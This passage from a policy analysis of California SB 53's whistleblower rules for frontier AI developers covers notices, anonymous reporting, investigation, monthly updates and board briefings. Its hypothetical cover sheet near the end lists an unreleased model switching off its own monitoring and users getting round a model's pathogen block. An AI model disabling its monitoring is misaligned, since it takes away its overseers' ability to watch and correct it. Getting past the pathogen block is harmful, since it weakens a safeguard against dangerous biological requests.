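The hardest thing to explain in the notice is that the standard for using the channel differs from the standard for protection. A covered employee can use the channel in good faith, which means having an honest belief. For protection, section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause, which means that the facts the employee had would lead a reasonable person to the same belief.

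If an engineer hears at lunch that colleagues skipped a biological weapons test promised in the company's published framework, and sincerely believes it, the belief is in good faith and the engineer may use the channel. However, a court might find the rumour insufficient for reasonable cause. If the engineer had checked the evaluation log and found no entry for the test, the belief would be reasonable, even if the team had in fact recorded the result elsewhere.

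Luskin objects that requiring more than good faith departs from standard whistleblower law. LawAI considers the reasonable-cause test friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law, and LawAI has the better argument. Section 1102.5 uses the same phrase, and section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who "reasonably" believe they are reporting fraud. The difficulty is what the employee must reasonably believe. A missing log entry may violate SB 53, but a danger that involves no violation has to reach the act's thresholds for casualties or damage. In Koch's survey of AI company staff, about half the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge such risks.

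A notice that promises protection for every good-faith report, without a company policy to back it, could lead someone to take a risk they don't understand. One that dwells on the legal test could frighten people off. For a large developer, an accurate version might read:

> You may report anonymously through this channel if you honestly believe that our work creates a serious public danger from a catastrophic risk, or that we have violated SB 53. SB 53 protects you from retaliation if you also have reasonable cause for that belief. You do not need proof, and you do not have to be right. You can also go straight to the California Attorney General or a federal authority without telling us first, with the same protection.

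If the company promises more than the law does, the notice should say so in a separate sentence, so that nobody mistakes a company policy for a statutory right. The notice should also give the Attorney General's hotline number and avoid suggesting that staff should try the internal channel first. A policy requiring this could be unlawful, because the act forbids any policy that prevents a covered employee from going to the authorities.

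Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The context points to California's, whose hotline covered employees may use. The question hardly matters in practice, because the US Attorney General counts as a federal authority either way. Luskin's doubt about whether disclosures to members of Congress are protected is more serious. LawAI shares that doubt, so a notice should not promise employees that they are protected if they write to a senator.

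The notice should name the protected recipients exactly, because a safety researcher may talk to outsiders as part of the job. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, says one of the three had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. Another says the company told them it had lost trust in them because they spoke too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny going beyond their jobs. Whoever is right, an outside evaluator is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so section 1107.1 would probably not protect sharing information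 with one.

### Whether staff know their rights

The available evidence comes mostly from AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In the 2025 interview, Koch said 55% of respondents to AIWI's survey did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, or where to find it, although the company said it had one. The vast majority had received no training, and some were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

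These figures are weak measurements. Koch gave no sample size, and AIWI circulated the survey through its own contacts and a public appeal, so the respondents may not be typical. They may also know more about reporting than their colleagues, in which case real awareness would be lower. The survey predates SB 53's notice duty, so it describes the problem the notices have to solve but cannot show whether they have worked.

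Employees may be reluctant to ask about reporting procedures, so a notice has to reach them without their asking for it. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes a respondent who was not well informed about their company's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI also reports a former insider's account that managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on internal reporting. A developer using the yearly notice can avoid that problem by requiring the same acknowledgement from everyone and not letting managers see any record of who opened the accompanying guidance.

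No survey of staff awareness appears to have been published since the notice duty began in January 2026. AIWI has opened a second survey, approved by Coventry University's ethics board, with questions about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. Without waiting for its results, developers that collect acknowledgements can run a short anonymous poll a month later to check whether staff know where the channel is and whether they may go straight to the Attorney General.

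## Taking in reports anonymously

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously and to send them monthly updates, so the channel must in effect let the company reply to someone it cannot identify. Companies usually do this with a two-way anonymous platform, on which they exchange messages with the reporter, normally through an outside vendor. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a compliance software vendor, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). OpenAI has a similar service, the Integrity Line, described in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

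### From the first login to the reply

Suppose an engineer finds that a promised safety test is missing from the evaluation log and decides to report it. The engineer opens the web address from the yearly notice on a personal phone at home. The vendor's page is public and requires no company login. The engineer describes the missing test, attaches any files and submits the report. Some services also take reports by telephone.

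The engineer can then return to the report through the platform. On EthicsPoint, NAVEX's reporting service, a reporter receives a case number, called the "report key", and chooses a password. *What to Expect During the Investigation Process*, an EthicsPoint page for one client company's staff, advises reporters to write both down and log in again within 7 to 10 business days to check for feedback or questions. The employer's investigator can post a question, such as which version of the model skipped the test, and the vendor holds it until the reporter returns. OpenAI may use its line to ask an anonymous reporter for more information or a meeting, and the reporter can refuse.

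The key and password are the reporter's only link to the case. EthicsPoint's client tells anyone who loses either to submit a new report. The reporter would then be unable to read the monthly updates SB 53 requires on the old report, so the new report should mention the old one. Reporters should also keep the key out of their work email and the company's password manager.

Some employers run the whole process on their own software. ServiceNow, which sells workplace systems, offers a reporting page that staff can open from their employer's internal portal. According to ServiceNow's *Anonymous Reporting Center* (2026), the portal signs employees out when the page opens, and the page gives them a key and a report number. Investigators see the report but not who submitted it. However, an employee may have just logged in under their own name on a company laptop, and signing out does not erase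 records of that login. Employees can avoid this problem by using an outside vendor's site from a personal device.

### What the vendor and the employer can see

The vendor runs the servers, so it can see the text, the attachments, the time of each visit and the device's internet address, although it may choose not to keep the address. It passes the report to the employer, as another NAVEX client explains to its staff in *About the Ethics Helpline*. The employer normally gets the text, the attachments, the date and any later messages. OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the promise covers only its reporting line.

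An employer has other records that could identify the engineer. If the engineer uses a work laptop, monitoring software may show that it opened the vendor's page at 14:02, eight minutes before the report arrived. Attachments are even riskier, because a file can carry its author's name or a watermark unique to the person who downloaded it, and the document system may have logged everyone who opened it. It is often safer to give a document's title and date and let the investigator get a clean copy.

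A developer can reduce this risk in its contract with the vendor by giving up any right to ask for connection data and requiring the vendor to delete that data within days. A court could still order the vendor to hand over whatever it has kept, so early deletion protects reporters better than a promise of secrecy.

### Twelve people saw the result

Technical anonymity means that no record connects a report to a person. The reporter can still be easy to identify, because the report reveals what they knew and the company often knows which people had that information.

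Suppose 12 people saw the evaluation result that a report describes. If all are equally likely to have written the report, each has a 1 in 12 chance, about 8%, of being the author. But managers rarely consider everyone equally likely. If they think one of the 12, a known critic, is five times as likely to report as each of the others, the chance they assign to the critic is 5/(5 + 11), or about 31%.

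| People who could have written the report | The critic's chance | Each other person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 covered employees | 5/304, under 2% | 1/304, about 0.3% |
| 12 who saw the result | 5/16, about 31% | 1/16, about 6% |
| 4 who also attended a meeting the report mentions | 5/8, about 63% | 1/8, about 13% |
| 3 on a restricted project | 5/7, about 71% | 1/7, about 14% |

The factor of five is a guess, but it is one a manager would make about an employee who had disagreed openly at work. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research and launch discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. That is sensible, but an employee who argues against a launch in a meeting, loses and then reports anonymously has already given managers a reason to suspect them first.

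In the group of 12, there is a 69% chance that somebody other than the critic wrote the report, yet the critic is the person most likely to be given fewer projects. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, and a critic who never used the channel might struggle to show that they disclosed anything. Their best argument would probably be that their original objection to a supervisor was a protected disclosure. For that argument to work, the critic would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

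Compartmentalised research further reduces the number of people who could have made a given report. Developers restrict access to their most sensitive work, such as unreleased models and tests of models' biological weapons capabilities, to protect it from spies and leakers. The findings most likely to amount to a catastrophic risk will therefore often have the fewest witnesses. The company can also identify those witnesses exactly, because its access controls record who opened each file.

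Leaving out details makes a reporter harder to identify because more people could have written the report, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. On a two-way platform, the engineer can begin with the framework commitment and the month in which the company broke it, ask who is handling the case, and add details only if the answer is reassuring. If the danger allows, waiting until more colleagues have seen the result also makes the engineer harder to identify.

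### No rule against looking for the author

SB 53 does not prohibit a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. Its text contains no ban on checking access logs, comparing writing styles or questioning possible authors one by one. LawAI makes the same point and adds that the act does not require a confidentiality policy.

The channel must be a "reasonable" process for anonymous disclosure, and courts must construe the act liberally. A developer that routinely identified its anonymous reporters would have trouble arguing that its process met this requirement. Evidence that a developer had searched for a reporter's identity would also help an employee who later sued, by showing that managers knew whom they were punishing. But a single discreet search that leads to nothing would probably not break any rule.

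If the company identifies and punishes an employee for reporting, the employee has to rely on the ban on retaliation, which may not cover someone who reported in good faith on thin evidence. LawAI adds that the state Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. Damages in a private lawsuit could be much larger.

A developer can write the missing rule itself. OpenAI has partly done so for its staff in the European Union. Unless the law requires disclosure, it promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or information from which others could deduce it, to anyone beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's consent. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the consent requirement appears only in the policy's EU appendix. Even the EU promise does not stop OpenAI from trying to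 identify a reporter. A stronger rule would forbid anyone at the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter and make any attempt a disciplinary offence. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as a report suggesting that its author is about to release a model's weights.

### Who receives the report

SB 53 lets the developer choose who receives reports. The recipient reads each report first and decides who sees it next, so the choice affects both the reporter's anonymity and the chance that the report leads to action.

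The legal department is a natural candidate to receive reports because its staff know how to preserve evidence and can tell whether an event triggers the duty to notify the state within 15 days. But AIWI cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. LawAI expects this conflict of interest to deter people from reporting. A company may also claim attorney-client privilege to withhold its lawyers' discussions of a report from an employee who later sues. AIWI criticised OpenAI for giving no assurance that it wouldn't do this.

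OpenAI's compliance team now runs the Integrity Line. AIWI had criticised the legal team's control of the earlier system and welcomed the change. Compliance staff are used to tracking cases and keeping names confidential, but they usually cannot judge a report about a model's behaviour, so they have to consult people who can. OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts and may take the concerns to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Each expert it consults might recognise the author, and in a small field that expert may well be one of the 12.

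A safety officer can understand the report without help and may have the authority to delay a release. Anthropic sends reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of powerful models, to the officer in charge of that policy. When AIWI wrote in December 2025, that officer was co-founder Jared Kaplan. However, the officer may have made or approved the decision being reported. If a report concerns the officer, it goes to Anthropic's president instead, so the accused person doesn't handle it, but the first reader is still a member of management.

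Reporting to a committee of independent directors avoids this problem, but its members meet too rarely to handle cases day to day. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI listed its legal department, human resources, managers and outside authorities as possible recipients of reports, but no board member or independent third party.

An outside body, such as a law firm or an ombudsman, could take in reports. It has no career at the company to protect and does not know the staff well enough to recognise an employee's phrasing. It could also rewrite a report to remove identifying details, but it would have to pass the report on, because SB 53's channel must carry disclosures to the developer. SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, so an employee who told only the outside body might not be covered. The outside body would also need secure access to confidential research,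 and the developer would be paying it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information, and an engineer could use it before deciding whether to report.

The best arrangement for most developers is probably an outside platform that sends each report to a compliance officer and an independent director at the same time, with a safety expert joining once both have checked for conflicts. The intake form should ask who must not see the report. SB 53 keeps accused officers and directors out of the quarterly briefing, but it has no similar rule for when a report first arrives, which is when an accused manager could do the most damage.

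### Garbled reports

Economists have suggested another way to protect people whom a company could easily identify, which is to intervene sometimes when no one has complained. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) models a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may commit it, and a monitor who may report it. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported, and the threat keeps the monitor silent. A principal who responds too readily to reports therefore stops receiving them. If the principal also intervenes sometimes without a complaint, an intervention no longer proves that anyone reported.

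In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) describe a survey method they call "hard garbling". A worker answers a yes-or-no question about misconduct. The system records every yes as a yes but changes a fixed share of the noes to yeses at random. Suppose 100 workers answer, 10 say yes, and the system changes 20% of the 90 noes. It records 28 yeses, so if a manager obtained the records, each worker marked yes would have only a 10 in 28 chance, about 36%, of having complained. The company can still recover the true rate by subtracting the 20% from the 28% and dividing by 80%, the share of noes left unchanged, which gives 10%.

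In their model, a worker who has suffered harassment reports it if

B + (1 − π)(S − pK) ≥ 0.

In the model, a worker gains B personally from telling the truth and expects to gain S once a complaint is on record. The record leaks with probability p, and a leak does the worker harm K, which rises with the probability that a recorded yes was real. The system changes a share π of noes to yeses. Fear keeps workers silent when pK is large. Raising π lowers K, because a recorded yes becomes weaker evidence that the worker complained. It also makes silence less safe, because the system may record a complaint from a silent worker anyway. The model assumes that nobody files a false complaint.

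In the older technique, randomised response, respondents roll a die in private and answer the sensitive question only on certain rolls. This depends on their following the instructions, and many do not. Hard garbling does not rely on respondents to do the randomising.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes a 2021 test of the method at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three changes to an ordinary survey: hard garbling with a 20% rate, extra conversation to build trust, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor.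 Interviewers who used garbling explained it and checked that workers understood.

When asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling, in which the system changes some "no" answers to "yes", raised those rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points after correction for the changed answers. Reports of physical and sexual harassment were therefore nearly four times as common as under direct questioning. Neither building trust nor leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had a clear effect overall, although there was weak evidence that leaving out those questions raised reports of physical harassment.

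In this factory, workers responded more to deniability than to being asked for less identifying information, which suggests that removing names from a form may not be enough. However, all of them had already received strong assurances of confidentiality, so removing a few questions may have added little.

Judging by the standard errors in Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), the true increase for each kind of harassment could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point or less to more than 8. The survey also measured a first use of the method, when an outside research institute made the calls and senior managers wanted to hear the answers. The researchers warn that, over time, managers might threaten harsher retaliation and workers might start accusing well-behaved managers.

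Garbling also limits how an employer can fairly respond to reports, because some accused managers will be innocent. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests mild responses, such as a training seminar or a more thorough yearly review, and further investigation before a dismissal.

### Whether garbling could protect technical reports

The method does not carry over directly to SB 53's channel. The factory survey recorded a yes or no from a known worker and made that answer deniable. An SB 53 report has no name attached, but its details can identify its author. If a report correctly describes an unpublished test result, someone who knew the result must have written it, and randomization cannot change that. A developer could have a language model write convincing decoy reports, but investigators would waste time on them, and directors would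 receive fabrications in a briefing meant to contain employees' disclosures.

Garbling could still work for a short regular survey alongside the channel. A developer might ask its 300 covered employees every quarter whether they know of a safety test that the company promised but did not run. Suppose six would say yes. If the system independently changed each no to a yes with a 20% chance, random variation in the number of changed answers would hide those six yeses. The researchers solved this by fixing the number in advance. If the system picks exactly 60 of the 300 people beforehand and records a yes for each of them whatever they say, a total above 60 proves that at least one other person answered yes, without showing who. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the number gives workers somewhat less protection if the records leak.

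The group the system picks has to be large. If it picked only two of the 12 people who saw the evaluation result, a genuine objector would be one of at most three possible people. The survey also cannot replace the channel, because SB 53 requires a process for disclosing information, and a yes answer provides very little. It could warn directors that people know of an unreported problem.

Another design, the escrow, holds a report until a second person files a matching one, so that nobody has to report alone. In the Bangladeshi data, among production teams where at least one worker reported a given kind of harassment, a second worker reported the same kind in only 8% to 17% of them, so requiring corroboration would have missed most cases. Twelve people who saw the same evaluation result could corroborate each other more easily than workers whom a supervisor harassed separately. But if 11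 of them stay silent, the company would not receive the only warning, and a dangerous model could go on sale in the meantime. An escrow would therefore be safe only if it were optional and the reporter chose a date on which the platform would release the report even without a match.

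## Investigating a report and sending monthly updates

SB 53 leaves the investigation of a report almost entirely to the developer. It requires only a monthly update to the reporter, and prescribes no steps, deadline or standard of proof.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons using an unrestricted version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model knows. If that version answers more than half of the test questions correctly, the framework forbids release without extra safeguards. On 4 May an engineer reports that the team tested only the ordinary version, which scored 31%, and that the company plans to release the model on 15 June. The engineer believes the unrestricted version would score above 50%.

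### From triage to closure

During triage, the first reader determines how urgent the report is and what it alleges. They should check whether the report describes a critical safety incident that has already happened, because the developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act does not define discovery, so it is safest to count from the day someone reads a credible report. The first reader should not reject a report for thin evidence, since a good-faith belief is enough to use the channel. The engineer's report describes no incident, but the company has six weeks until the release. The report makes two claims, that the company broke its framework and that the model is dangerous, and each needs its own answer.

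The conflict check comes before anyone else sees the report. It should exclude whoever ran the test, whoever approved the shortcut and anyone whose bonus depends on the release date. Employers often manage conflicts of interest badly. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, which draws on the accounting firm's research for the British government, lists this as a weakness, along with inconsistent investigations and a lack of engagement with the people who report.

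The company then assigns the case to a lead investigator who knows how to preserve evidence and interview people. The investigator will usually need a technical reviewer from another team or an outside evaluator. The reviewer needs access to the model and the logs, and enough computing power to repeat a test. The investigator also needs the authority to ask for a delay to the release, because a correct finding may otherwise come too late to affect it.

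Investigators should first copy the logs, messages and model versions before anyone deletes them, then review documents, and then hold interviews. Requesting one log the day after a report arrives can suggest who wrote the report, so the investigator might ask for the logs of several models, as in a routine audit. Colleagues may still guess who the reporter is. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied callers to a British advice line. Of the 66 whose last recorded step was to approach a specialist channel, such as a hotline or compliance team, at least 37 had already told a manager. Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise investigators to assume that others know who the reporter is.

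The company should make a separate finding on each claim and give its reasons. It can act before it reaches those findings, for example by postponing a release, and it should close the case only after it has taken the actions it decided on.

### When the facts are agreed and the risk is disputed

A report of a false invoice concerns a past payment. The investigator checks whether the supplier delivered anything and where the money went, and accounting rules determine whether the payment was improper. People may lie about the facts, but once the investigator has established them, there is little left to dispute.

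In the engineer's case, an investigator could confirm from the logs in an afternoon that nobody tested the unrestricted version, which would settle the claim about the framework. The claim about danger is a forecast, and people with the same information may disagree about it.

Running the missing test helps but may not settle the disagreement. Suppose the unrestricted version answers 94 of 200 questions correctly, or 47%. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 54%. The product manager can point out that 47% is below the limit, and the engineer can reply that the range extends above it and that a more skilled tester would get a higher score from the model. A biologist might doubt that a question-and-answer test measures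 what a novice could do in a laboratory.

The word "substantiated" therefore needs a definition before the first report arrives. If it means that the investigator expects the harm to happen, almost no safety report will qualify. If it means that the reporter was sincere, nearly all will. A workable definition asks three questions:

- Are the reported facts more likely than not correct?
- Do they amount to a violation of SB 53, including a breach of the developer's own framework?
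- Would qualified reviewers who did not work on the model consider the danger a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, even if they would put its probability lower?

A report would count as substantiated if the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes. This follows the act's standard, under which a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" but need not be probable. If the reviewers disagree about the danger, the file should record that the facts are confirmed and the risk is disputed, with each side's estimate, so that directors can see the disagreement. Marking such a case "unsubstantiated" would hide it and make the company's substantiation rate impossible to compare with those of other companies.

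Under this test, investigators will substantiate some warnings that most experts think are mistaken. That is tolerable because finding a risk does not mean accusing anyone. To find that a manager deliberately skipped a test and concealed it, investigators should require the same proof as in a fraud case and give the manager a chance to answer.

### What the monthly update must cover

The update must cover the status of the investigation and the actions the developer has taken in response to the report. The act leaves five practical matters open.

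**Acknowledgement.** Nothing requires the company to confirm that it has received a report, so a reporter could wait a month before hearing anything. A platform's automatic receipt proves only that the system stored the message. It takes very little effort for a person to send a short reply within a few days that gives the role of whoever is handling the case.

A monthly update can give an investigation's status as "under review," but it falls short of the duty if it leaves out an action the company has taken. A false update may also violate the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is not limited to public statements. A large developer that told an engineer who filed a report that it had run a test, knowing that it had not, could therefore face a civil penalty. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

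The act sets no end date for the monthly updates. On a narrow reading, the duty ends with the investigation, so a company that closed a case in the third week would never have to update the reporter. The Legislature cannot have intended that. The better practice is to continue the updates until the company has completed the last action it promised, and then to send a final message with the finding and the reasons for it.

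The reporter has no right to appeal, but a developer can offer a single review by an independent director or outside expert. If it doesn't, a reporter who has new evidence can submit another report, which restarts the developer's duty to send monthly updates.

If an anonymous reporter never logs in, the company cannot reach them and can only post each update on the platform and keep a dated copy. It should not close the case just because the reporter doesn't reply, since the danger does not depend on whether they follow up. If only the reporter can supply a missing fact, the company can post a dated question, finish the investigation with the information it has, and reopen the case if an answer arrives later.

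### Two updates on the engineer's report

By 1 June, the company has confirmed what the logs show, ordered the missing test and put the release on hold. It could send this:

> Thank you for your report. We take all concerns seriously. Our review is ongoing and we are taking appropriate steps. We will write again next month.

Or it could send this:

> We have confirmed that the team tested only the ordinary version of the model. We promised in our framework to test the unrestricted version, so this part of your report is correct. We have not yet decided whether the model is dangerous. Two reviewers who did not work on it will run the missing test by 8 June. The release you mentioned will not go ahead until an independent director has read their results. Do you know of any earlier run that we may have missed? We will write again by 10 June. You can contact the California Attorney General at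 any time.

The longer message lets the engineer check whether the investigators understood the report, correct them if they did not, and answer their question. The engineer can also judge whether it is safe to wait, because the test will come before the planned release and somebody outside management has to see the result. If no message arrives by 10 June, the engineer still has five days before the original release date to call the Attorney General.

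The engineer can't judge the company's response from the words "appropriate steps" in the shorter message. LawAI sees monthly updates as valuable partly because they let an employee take the matter outside the company if the response is inadequate. The shorter message probably also breaks the law, because it omits the test and the hold.

Company lawyers may still prefer the shorter update, because confirming a breach gives the engineer written evidence to show a regulator and stronger grounds for the "reasonable cause" that section 1107.1 requires for protection. This disadvantages the company only when the report was right.

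### Privilege, privacy and trade secrets

A company can legitimately leave its lawyers' conclusions out of an update. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, and a company that shares that advice with a reporter may lose the right to withhold it from an opponent in court. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so the simplest solution is to keep two documents. The investigator writes a factual record of what happened and what the company did, and the lawyers assess the company's liability in a separate memo. Updates draw only on the factual record. If lawyers run the whole investigation and label everything privileged, the company will have very little left to tell the reporter.

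When the company disciplines someone, an update can protect that person's privacy by stating that the company has dealt with the conduct, without giving a name or a penalty. Privacy is less of a problem for safety reports than for fraud reports, because the actions a safety reporter cares about most, such as a new test, a safeguard or a delayed release, concern the model rather than an employee.

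Trade secrets are harder to handle because the company does not know who is reading. The person with the key to the case is probably an employee, but might be a competitor or a journalist who sent in a plausible guess. Updates should therefore confirm or correct details in the report without adding new ones about the model. The useful update above reveals little beyond the date of a test.

SB 53 has no redaction rule for monthly updates, but it has one for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from those documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. A company could follow the same rule in its updates. For example, it could tell the person who filed the report that it has fixed the weakness but cannot explain the method for security reasons, which is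 much more informative than saying nothing.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for whistleblowing in member states, strikes a similar balance. It preserves legal privilege and guarantees people accused in a report the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard. Under its preamble, companies should inform reporters as fully as possible without prejudicing the inquiry or the rights of the accused.

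### The European time limits

The directive requires member states to make companies with 50 or more workers run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and have an impartial person or department follow up on it. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must give feedback, which the directive defines as information on the action "envisaged or taken" and on the grounds for it.

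SB 53 requires more frequent updates than the directive but is looser about their content. After three months, an engineer in California should have had three updates, while one in Paris might have had only an acknowledgement and one substantive message. That message has to give reasons, which SB 53 does not require of its updates. According to the directive's preamble, a company that has not yet decided what to do should tell the reporter so and explain what further feedback to expect.

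| | SB 53 channel | Company channel under the EU directive | EU AI Office's whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | None required | Within 7 days | Within 7 working days |
| Later messages | Every month | Feedback within 3 months of acknowledgement | Decision on competence within 14 working days; feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| Reasons for the response | Not required | Required | Not specified |
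| Anonymous reports | Must be possible | Each member state decides whether companies must accept them | Accepted |

The directive also protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they told the company first, if no appropriate action follows in time. A company's silence alone is not enough, unless the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. SB 53 does not protect public disclosures, however long the company or the Attorney General takes to respond.

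Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. On the same day, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, including duties to address loss of control and chemical and biological risks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office had opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Anonymous reporters can follow their case and answer questions through the tool's inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The time limits in the table come from Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Some member states may be late in applying the change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the act, so protection may vary in practice.

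The engineer in California could probably use the tool, which is open to people who work with providers of general-purpose models. But the AI Office is neither the California Attorney General nor a US federal authority, so section 1107.1 would not protect that disclosure. The easiest policy for a developer with staff on both continents is to combine the stricter parts of each regime by acknowledging a report within seven days, sending an update every month and giving a reasoned response within three months.

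### Whether silence drives reporters out or makes them give up

Supporters of deadlines often argue that a company's silence after a report leads to leaks. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* criticised the governor's experts for recommending no timelines, arguing that insiders left "up in the air" may go public. The directive's preamble also gives reducing public disclosures as a reason to provide feedback, but it adds that people stay quiet when they doubt that reporting works.

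Vandekerckhove and Phillips offer some of the best evidence on what people do after a first attempt to raise a concern fails. They coded advisers' notes from 1,000 cases that a British charity, Public Concern at Work, advised on by telephone between August 2009 and December 2010, recording whom each caller had told, in what order, and what happened. In 868 of the cases, the caller had already raised a concern at least once.

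| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | To a union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Second | 484 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Third | 142 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45% | 50% | 5% |

People who persist do move outwards, but most of the 868 did not get that far. 44% had no recorded second attempt, 40% tried again inside the organisation and only 13% made their second attempt outside it. On these figures, someone whose report is ignored is more likely to give up than to go to the media, which only a handful of callers had done at any stage.

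Callers most often said that nothing had happened as a result of their report. After a first attempt, 16% believed that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation was under way, and after a second, 25% did. At the first attempt, the share was 38% for specialist channels and 11% for line managers, although the 38% comes from only 21 callers. For regulators it was 53%, based on 19 callers. Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing*, a report on the same 1,000 cases, found that the share whose concern led to any investigation rose from 20% at the first attempt to 52% at the third. Persistence may have helped, but the people who tried three times may also have had the strongest cases.

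These data overrepresent failures, because people whose employers fixed the problem have little reason to call an advice line. The notes also end with each caller's last conversation, so some of the 44% may have tried again later. The researchers did not record whether employers kept callers informed, so a caller who reported that nothing had been done may have worked for a company that was investigating without telling anyone. Monthly updates are meant to prevent this, but the study cannot show that they would have changed what callers did next.

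Other research that Vandekerckhove and Phillips review suggests that retaliation, rather than silence, often drives people to take their concerns outside. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a 1999 study and found that attempts to discredit or punish them were the main reason worried employees became determined opponents. Lewis and Vandekerckhove found in 2015 that staff of Britain's National Health Service who had followed the official whistleblowing procedure were more likely than others to go outside when it failed them. The same could happen at AI developers, whose channels are also official procedures. Their researchers may also find new jobs more easily than the nurses and care workers who made up much of the British sample, and so have less to lose by speaking publicly.

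Public Concern at Work concluded that employers usually get no more than two chances to listen to a concern. In an SB 53 channel, whether a reporter contacts the company again may depend mostly on the acknowledgement and the first monthly update.

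## Briefing officers and directors each quarter

Section 1107.1 requires a large frontier developer to share "the disclosures and responses" from its channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The person who made a report hears from the company every month, but the directors, who can overrule management, may hear about it only once a quarter. The clause does not specify a committee or format, or require minutes. A developer could comply by posting a file to the directors' online portal, even if nobody opened it.

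### The reports themselves, not a summary

Greenberg Traurig tells employers that they must share "summaries" of the disclosures and responses. The clause does not use that word, and Luskin describes the clause correctly. The California Legislature used "summary" elsewhere in the act, for the risk assessments that developers publish or send to the state, so its absence here looks deliberate. A summary could also hide how serious a report is. For example, "One concern about evaluation procedure, now resolved" could describe a report that a team hid a failed weapons test.

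"Responses" must include an employee's later messages as well as the company's replies, because the exception for accused officers refers to allegations that a covered employee makes "in a disclosure or response". Directors should therefore get the whole exchange, including any message in which the reporter disputes the company's finding.

*SB 1047*, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a stricter version of this clause, which would have required developers to share "each disclosure and response" and keep them all for seven years. SB 53 refers to "the disclosures" instead and sets no retention period. "The disclosures" most naturally means all of them, though a company might argue that it can pick which reports to share. The missing retention period matters more, because without a file or minutes nobody could later prove what the directors received.

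SB 53 does not define "officer". At some companies the officers are a handful of people the board appoints, while at others dozens of vice presidents hold the title. Each extra reader might recognise who wrote a report, so the developer should adopt the narrow definition in writing before the first report arrives. It should also remove identifying details from each report and tell directors what kind of detail it removed.

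### What directors need to see

Suppose a board meets on 30 June 2027 and the channel has received three reports since its last briefing, including the engineer's report of 4 May about the skipped test. A one-page cover sheet, with the full exchanges attached, might look like this:

| | Received 17 January | Received 4 May | Received 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Users can get round an older model's block on pathogen questions | The team skipped a test promised in the framework | An unreleased model switched off its own monitoring |
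| Classification | Catastrophic risk | Violation of SB 53; catastrophic risk | Possible critical safety incident |
| Age | 164 days | 57 days | 8 days |
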